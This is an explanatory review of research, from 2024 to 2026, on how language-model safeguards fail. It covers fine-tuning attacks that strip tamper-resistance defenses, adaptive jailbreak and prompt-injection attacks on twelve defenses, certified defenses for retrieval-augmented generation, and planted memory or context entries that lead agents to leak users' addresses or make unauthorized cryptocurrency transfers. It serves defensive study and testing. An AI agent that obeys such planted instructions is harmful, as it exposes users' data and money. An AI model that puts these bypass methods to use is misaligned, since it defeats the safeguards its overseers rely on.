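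They also tested the Princeton recovery training on a Gemma 2 model. When a response began with 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest harmful opening used in the original training, the retrained model still refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training therefore works on openings well beyond the lengths it used, but it becomes less effective as they get longer.

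*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026, reports that fine-tuning on data with ordinary, harmless answers can still weaken three aligned models. None of these results gives a failure rate for the newest private models, whose developers may restrict both prefilling and fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models still represent harm deep into an answer, even when they go on writing it, which limits what "shallow" can mean. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, many models stopped and refused. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at the marker could also separate harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy. The classifier kept working after further fine-tuning of the model,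 including on harmful data, so a provider could use it to monitor the customized models it hosts.

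## 2024 to 2026: testing language-model safeguards against adaptive attackers

A provider can restrict fine-tuning or monitor the models it hosts, but neither measure works once anyone can download the weights. The developer of an open-weight model needs a safeguard that survives further training by an attacker. In 2024 two teams announced methods that seemed to achieve this.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested both safeguards by rerunning the defenders' own attacks with small changes. The team included Xie, Mittal and Henderson from Princeton, and Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski from Google.

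### Two safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed the first method, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. They reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The other method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is meant to keep a model from relearning knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scramble the model's representations of these subjects. They then use a form of adversarial training in which the attacker alters the weights instead of an image:

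minimize over θ: λ₁ · average over attacks of [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions about dangerous text are close to random, and L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text well. Computing an exact gradient through a whole fine-tuning run would take a great deal of computation, so the trainer computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

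Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that uses specialist knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing gives a score of 25%, and the unprotected Llama 3 model scored about 70% on the biology questions. The team originally claimed, based on tests with 28 attacks, that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

### Small changes to the attacks

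RepNoise's test code presented the attacker's training examples in the same order every time, so the attack had no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

Repeating attacks also defeated TAR. The TAR paper had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score only to about 45%. In five runs of each attack, the highest score was above 60% for all three. The original scores fell within the range of the new runs, so the paper had not misreported them. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defender has to report the worst case.

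The attacks were more reliable with a standard training program than with the defenders' own code. RepNoise's code calculated the attacker's loss on the questions and the blank padding after short examples, as well as on the answers. About three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Qi and colleagues kept this overlap in their main tests to stay close to the original setup.

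The researchers found a more revealing weakness by looking at how TAR resisted attacks. In some fine-tuning runs, the first few steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. So they started with a very small step size, increased it over 100 steps instead of 30, and then gradually reduced it. This attack consistently recovered most of the biology score.

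Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid this kind of weakness. They found that an earlier training objective disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and chose theirs because it kept working throughout the simulated attacks. The Princeton result suggests that TAR still depended partly on early instability. In this way, TAR resembles the image defenses that appeared robust because they deprived PGD of useful gradients.

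The original TAR paper had already reported that the defense largely failed against LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But only 2 of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main table gave an average over all 28. If the other 26 attacks left a model at 25% and the two LoRA attacks raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%. That would look like near-total protection, even though any attacker who tried LoRA would succeed.

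### Knowledge that was still there

RepNoise and TAR were both supposed to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if the information were gone, training on unrelated data couldn't bring it back. Yet training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on harmless text it was meant to remember restored most of its score on the dangerous biology questions.

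The researchers raised the first TAR model's score without fine-tuning it. It scored about 25% when they took the letter it ranked highest as its answer, and above 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers.

A second version of TAR fixed this problem but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also did worse on tests unrelated to weapons. The table compares it with the unprotected model. Because TAR was sensitive to small changes in prompt format, the researchers used whichever of two formats gave the better result.

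| Test | Unprotected Llama 3 | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests from the group's 2023 fine-tuning study. The last two rows show that protecting against one kind of misuse weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

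### The defenders' response

Qi and colleagues checked their versions of RepNoise and TAR with the methods' inventors, and they thank Rosati and three members of the TAR team for their comments. Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that high learning rates could break RepNoise.

The TAR team released its second model in October 2024. In their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), they explained that the data for preserving the first model's ordinary abilities had been contaminated, and asked evaluators to use the new model. According to the Princeton researchers, biology text had ended up in that data.

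The final TAR paper makes a narrower claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. It tests 26 attacks and averages over several random seeds. The average biology score after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method. The Princeton attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute this claim. But an average of 35.2% could still include a few attacks that succeeded almost completely.

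Qi and colleagues recommend this kind of narrowing, as long as defenders state the limits clearly. They compare it to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which might certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning would still be useful to an honest customer. Whatever threat model they choose, defenders should try attacks designed for their defense, vary the random seeds and settings, and report the worst result.

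### Have newer safeguards held up?

Stephen Casper and colleagues observed in 2025 that defenders often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that simple attacks could still get past such defenses.

*TamperBench* addresses the Princeton criticism about settings by searching over them separately for each combination of model and attack. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Triplet was among the best defenses that developers apply during safety training, but that doesn't mean it stops a determined attacker.

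The most promising approach may be to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes, so that the model never learns it. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest advance so far but warns that safeguards are still very easy to remove. It adds that attackers may be able to use another AI model for the engineering work, in which case a safeguard mostly raises their costs.

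Safeguards that survive fine-tuning may still not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, and without changing any weights.

### Twelve defenses against hostile text

Most attackers have no access to the model's weights and can only send text. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, while in prompt injection it is someone else, who plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

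The paper came from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other organizations, not from the Princeton group. One of its main contributors, Sitawarin, was the lead author of DARTS and a co-author of StruQ, one of the twelve defenses.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and did not tightly limit computation. The table shows how often their automated attacks succeeded.

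| Type of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input or model | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
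| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On a standard set of them, the reported success rate was 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on its own benchmark. They also don't show how much an attack would cost in practice. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

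Some of the defenses failed in the same ways as earlier image defenses. The attacks fooled the model and its filter together, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks had fooled image classifiers and their detectors. Training on a fixed set of attacks also failed, as it had for images. Madry and colleagues had instead computed new attacks throughout training.

### Why text is harder to test than images

Evaluations of image classifiers usually use an agreed limit on how much an attacker can change an image, such as 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. This limit makes "robust accuracy" a definite quantity, even if nobody can compute it exactly. Text has no comparable limit. A jailbreaker can write a story, invent a policy or spread a request over several messages, and someone with access to the model's weights can change them too. Defenders therefore have to choose a threat model themselves, and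 their choice affects the result.

Language-model evaluators also lack a reliable automatic attack. Image researchers have PGD, which takes little compute and finds weaknesses far better than a person could, and AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench. With its usual settings, GCG, the text attack from 2023, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a 20-token string. Researchers therefore often reuse old jailbreak prompts or run an attack like GCG without adapting it.

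People are still better than automated attacks at breaking text defenses. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together solved every case. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because a case counted as solved if any participant succeeded. Public products face a similar risk, since a single user can find a jailbreak and share it.

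Even deciding whether an attack worked is harder for text than for images. A program can check whether an image attack made the classifier give the wrong label. For text, evaluators usually use another model to judge whether the answer is harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be manipulated. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Similarly, in the durability study, the standard way of reading TAR's answers missed knowledge that human readers could find.

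### Preparing for attacks that training didn't cover

Defenders who can't list every attack in advance need a model that is robust to new ones. The Princeton group had worked on this problem with images since at least 2022, when Sihui Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed a training penalty to improve robustness to unforeseen attacks. In 2023 the group built MultiRobustBench, a benchmark of robustness to multiple attacks.

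In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) treat new attacks somewhat like newly discovered software flaws. The defender trains a model against one known attack, deploys it, and fine-tunes it whenever researchers discover another. But fine-tuning on the new attack makes the model less resistant to the old one.

They reduce the forgetting by adding a penalty to the training loss:

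penalty = λ · average over x of [ max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

h(x) is the list of scores the classifier gives image x, and x′ is an altered version of x. The penalty discourages the model from changing its scores much under attack, even when the label stays correct. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference between a model's average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the largest score changes the two attacks can cause, plus a sampling error. If the constant is 1 and the attacks can move the scores by 0.2 and 0.3 on average, the losses differ by at most 0.5, ignoring the sampling error. A model whose scores change little under both attacks therefore can't be much weaker against one than the other.

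The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. One limits the total size of the pixel changes, and the other slightly warps the image.

| Training | Pixel changes | Warping |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes only | 69.70% | 2.08% |
| Pixel changes only, with penalty | 69.84% | 48.23% |
| Then fine-tuned on warping | 45.45% | 54.50% |
| Then fine-tuned on warping, with penalty throughout | 62.22% | 61.50% |

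The second row is the most striking because the model had never trained on warped images. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points.

Dai and colleagues then added two more attacks and counted an image as robust only if it survived all four. Adding the penalty to a fine-tuning method that mixes old and new attacks raised the share of robust images from 29.44% to 34.92%. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave 37.44%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

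Protection against unforeseen attacks remained weak. When the researchers trained a model on pixel changes alone and tested it against twelve kinds of attack, the share of images it classified correctly under all twelve rose from 0.10% to only 5.94%. A defender would still have to update the model quickly each time a new attack was discovered.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), which Mittal co-wrote with Ruoxi Jia and others, proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of old techniques. The researchers extracted techniques from published attacks, reduced them to a smaller set of basic ones and trained models on many combinations. They report that the models better resisted jailbreaks left out of training. The method's success against future attacks depends on attackers continuing to use familiar techniques, which a test on past attacks can't guarantee.

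### Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

Another possible defense, which needs no training on attacks, is to give reasoning models more time to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer made many attacks less successful.

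In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 12 open models. The team included Mittal, and Sitawarin and Sehwag were advisers. The researchers controlled how long the models reasoned by cutting off the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop early.

Longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to apply. The researchers told the models to ignore any instructions inside a block of data. With a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the planted instructions, and with 16,000 tokens it ignored about 75%. Over the same range, the rate at which it kept a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, perhaps because it is often unclear which requests a model should refuse.

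These results are based only on the final answer, but many open models and some commercial ones also show their reasoning to the user. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made every result worse. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models.

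They explain this with a simple probability. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token independently has a 0.0001 probability of revealing the secret, the chance that it appears is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Part of the effect of longer reasoning comes from the counting method, since adding text can't remove a secret that has already appeared.

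The practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. A secret or instructions for a crime are as useful to an attacker in the visible reasoning as in the answer. But an attacker who plants instructions in a document usually wants the model to follow them, so it may not matter if the reasoning only mentions them.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Some models can use outside tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can cause harm before the final answer. In a simulation, one such model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. Participants in a public competition did so at least ten times from each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

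Wu and colleagues mostly used existing collections of attacks, and they acknowledge that attacks designed to target the reasoning itself might do more damage. The improvements they measured might therefore shrink against an adaptive attacker. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that training on attacked data increases the benefit, so longer reasoning is unlikely to replace adversarial training.

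## 2024 to 2026: from masked patches to corrupted documents and agents

Longer reasoning helped language models ignore some of the instructions planted in their input, but it came with no guarantee. Members of the Princeton group had already built a defense with a guarantee for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine or database finds passages related to the user's question and the model reads them with the question before answering. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search both use RAG.

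When a language model answers from search results, anyone who can get a page into those results can influence the answer. The page might contain a false claim, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain, or an instruction telling the model what to answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted a repeated instruction in one of ten retrieved passages. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions about recent news.

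### Planted documents and patches

The threat model resembles the one for adversarial patches, in that the attacker knows the defense and fully controls a bounded part of the input. A defender can therefore use the same strategy, which is to limit how much of the evidence the attacker can affect and then combine the evidence so that the affected part can't decide the result.

Limiting how much an attacker can affect is easier with documents than with images. PatchGuard gave up a lot of accuracy to do it, but documents are already separate, so the defender only has to run the model on each one alone.

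Combining the results is harder because the answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, as a classifier's do. "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all correct answers to the same question, but a simple vote would count them as three different ones. Xiang and colleagues cite PatchGuard among the earlier certified defenses, which mostly dealt with classification.

### RobustRAG: one answer per document

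Their defense, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each passage separately, or reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. One planted passage can then corrupt only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, the defense takes a majority vote. If the attacker plants k′ passages, the result is certain to stay the same when

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

where only the remaining genuine passages count.

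Suppose an attacker plants one of the ten passages a search returns, pushing out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. If six of the remaining nine support "Everest", two support "K2" and one gives "I don't know", the planted passage can only narrow the vote to six against three. If the nine had split five to four, it could force a tie, so the defense could guarantee nothing. With one planted passage, the winner needs a lead of at least two among the genuine passages.

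For short written answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. Suppose a keyword needs a count of three to be kept, and the nine genuine answers contain "Everest" six times, "Nepal" twice and "K2" once. An attacker who controls one additional answer can decide only whether "Nepal" is kept, because "Everest" always is, and "K2" or a new word such as "Fuji" never is. The researchers run the model on both possible keyword sets and certify the question if both answers are correct.

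Keywords lose too much information in longer texts, so another version combines the passages one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage. No probability exceeds 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If A and B are the two highest totals from the genuine passages, the leading token is safe when

A − B > η + k′

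Here η is the lead that the defense requires before it uses the token chosen from the passages. When the lead is smaller, the defense uses the token the model would have written without any passages. If the attacker could switch the choice between these two tokens, the certification procedure follows both continuations and records the worst finished text.

### Clean and certified accuracy

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten passages. In the certified column, one of the ten is planted. RobustRAG used majority voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. Another language model scored the biographies out of 100.

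| Task | No passages | Ordinary RAG, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | 21.0% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| News, short answers | 2.0% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 10.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| Biographies | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG barely affects clean accuracy in question answering, but it lowers the quality of generated biographies. Certified accuracy is about half as high for short written answers as for multiple choice, because the attacker can influence free text in more ways. Each question set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

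RobustRAG cut the planted instruction's success rate from 97% to 12% and still answered 64% of the news questions correctly. The attack wasn't designed to beat RobustRAG, so accuracy against the worst possible passage is between the certified 34% and the measured 64%.

The certificates in the table assume that the attacker adds a passage. An attacker who can rewrite an existing passage may also remove the best evidence. With another model, Mistral-7B, allowing rewrites lowered certified accuracy on short news answers from 38% to 28%.

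RobustRAG makes ten calls, but each reads only one passage, so it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG rather than ten times as long.

### ReliabilityRAG: using rank and contradiction

Xiang and colleagues had ignored search rankings because attackers can manipulate them. *ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues including Wu, Xiang and Mittal (2025), argued that rankings still carry useful information. Search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, so planting a page at the top is harder than planting one further down.

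ReliabilityRAG also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The defense then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model reads that set to write the final answer. If documents 1 and 3 support one answer and documents 2 and 4 support another, the sets are the same size, so the defense picks 1 and 3, which include the highest-ranked document.

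Reading the selected documents in full keeps information that keywords leave out. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attacked columns, one of the ten contained a planted instruction.

| Defense | Natural Questions: clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies: clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
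| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The biggest gain is on biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored almost as well as the undefended model did without an attack.

For longer lists, the defense repeatedly samples two documents, favoring higher-ranked ones, and compares the resulting answers. With 50 documents and Mistral-7B, its accuracy on news questions was 71.8% when the planted document ranked last but 55.2% when it ranked first. RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate than this defense when the planted document ranked first.

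ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. The defense selects exactly the genuine documents if the contradiction checker never errs, genuine documents never conflict, and fewer than half of the documents are planted. Shen and colleagues also proved a version for an imperfect checker, but it assumes that errors on different pairs of documents are independent. A document worded to fool the checker would probably fool it in many comparisons.

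They tested one such wording. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted document makes the model answer "A or B", which the checker rarely classifies as contradicting A. When the planted document was ranked first of 50, this wording increased how often the defense kept it, from 61.4% of questions to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually answered A when it read the other documents.

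A more dangerous document would affect the model differently when read alone than when read with others, for example through an instruction to answer A if it is the only document and B otherwise. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this attack but didn't test it. They argue that the document must eventually contradict the genuine ones, but the checker receives only the answers produced from each document alone. RobustRAG doesn't have this weakness when it isolates every passage, because the model never reads a planted passage alongside genuine ones.

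### Limits and outside tests

Some questions need several documents. To say where a film's director was born, a model may need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Neither page is enough alone, so RobustRAG could receive ten replies of "I don't know". Its inventors suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. Putting several passages in each group also helps if the right ones end up together, but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, and a single planted passage can corrupt one of them.

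Both defenses also need enough good documents. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are planted, and irrelevant passages lower that threshold. In the data that Shen and colleagues collected, only 26% of the passages for an average news question contained the correct answer. At that rate, two or three of ten passages would be useful, so three planted ones could match or outnumber them.

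*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which presents a rival defense, reports attack success rates of 73%, 79% and 80% against RobustRAG. Some of its experiments used ten planted passages for every genuine one, a ratio RobustRAG's certificates don't cover. High failure rates in those settings wouldn't contradict the certificates, but they matter if an attacker can plant most of the passages on a narrow topic. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a newer certified defense that uses RobustRAG as a baseline, still needs a majority of genuine passages.

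A defender could instead try to keep planted documents out of the search results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes defenses at this stage, but explains that the usual majority-vote guarantee doesn't carry over because it covers a single decision, and a search returns several documents. According to *SilentRetrieval* (2026), in a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defenses, attacks worked less well on larger document collections.

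Open-ended answers are hard to certify because there is no single correct text. RobustRAG's biography certificates depend on another language model's scores, so they are only as meaningful as those scores. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead limits how far planted passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text. It mainly addresses false information rather than planted instructions, and a small shift in meaning could still change an important date.

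The usual measure of success can also be misleading. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defense. They found that defenses sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before. The ranking of defenses also depended on whether an answer had to endorse the false claim or only mention it. RobustRAG's tests counted mentions, so an answer naming both Everest and Fuji would have counted as both correct and a successful attack.

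Researchers now use adaptive attacks against RAG defenses too. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports defenses that fail only when the attacker adapts, and compares them with the image defenses that Carlini, Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke. RobustRAG's certificates, like PatchCleanser's, hold against adaptive attackers within their threat models.

### Corrupted plans in web agents

An agent uses a language model to take actions, such as clicking links or sending messages, and stores its history and plans in memory between steps. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), by a Princeton team that included Mittal, showed that false entries in this memory could misdirect financial agents. On ElizaOS, a platform for such agents, false entries led to unauthorized cryptocurrency transfers.

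Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, extended the attack to two web-browsing agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, both running on GPT-4o. The attacker inserts steps into the agent's stored context. During a recipe search, the added steps might make the agent find nearby restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to choose the closest, and send the user's address to the attacker's site.

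Warnings in the agent's instructions and markers around web content stopped most ordinary prompt injections. These defenses did not cover the agent's stored context, where one insertion still exposed private data in 46% of tests on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

Opinions were much easier to change than facts. Insertions related to the user's task succeeded 94.7% of the time on questions of opinion and 18.7% on factual questions.

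These experiments assume that the attacker can already write to the agent's storage, which takes more access than planting a web page. Patlan and colleagues point to unprotected files on users' devices, third-party cloud services and malicious browser extensions as possible routes. An attacker may also get in through an earlier prompt injection that the agent saves to its memory.

### Messages that cross between users

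In a shared workspace, an attacker may only need to send the agent a message. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that serve several people in one chat in *MURMUR*. For example, one user asks the agent to include a certain link in all reminders, and the agent later puts it in other people's reminders. A filter that blocks instructions does little to help, because the agent is supposed to follow users' instructions.

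The attack succeeded in 69.4% of tests with GPT-4.1 and 84.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. An input filter reduced these rates to 43.3% and 56.3%. When five tasks ran at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of them.

Standard prompt injections succeeded at most 3.8% of the time in the two environments where the researchers compared them. These injections were fixed, published attacks, not adaptive ones.

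As a defense, the researchers sorted users into groups by task and let the agent see only the history of the relevant group. Like RobustRAG, this limits what a bad input can affect instead of trying to recognize it. No attack succeeded in their tests, but GPT-4.1 completed only 66.7% of the Slack tasks, down from 81.3%. The defense has no proof of robustness, and it can't stop an attacker within the victim's group. An adaptive attacker could also word a message so that the agent assigns it to the victim's group. The researchers left such adaptive attacks for future work.

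Shared memory is also a weakness when several agents work together. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a malicious agent plants false records that later sway the others. Even when an auditing agent checked the records of the agents' collaboration, the attack succeeded without being flagged in 45.8% of tests on one set of questions and 67.2% on a set of medical questions.
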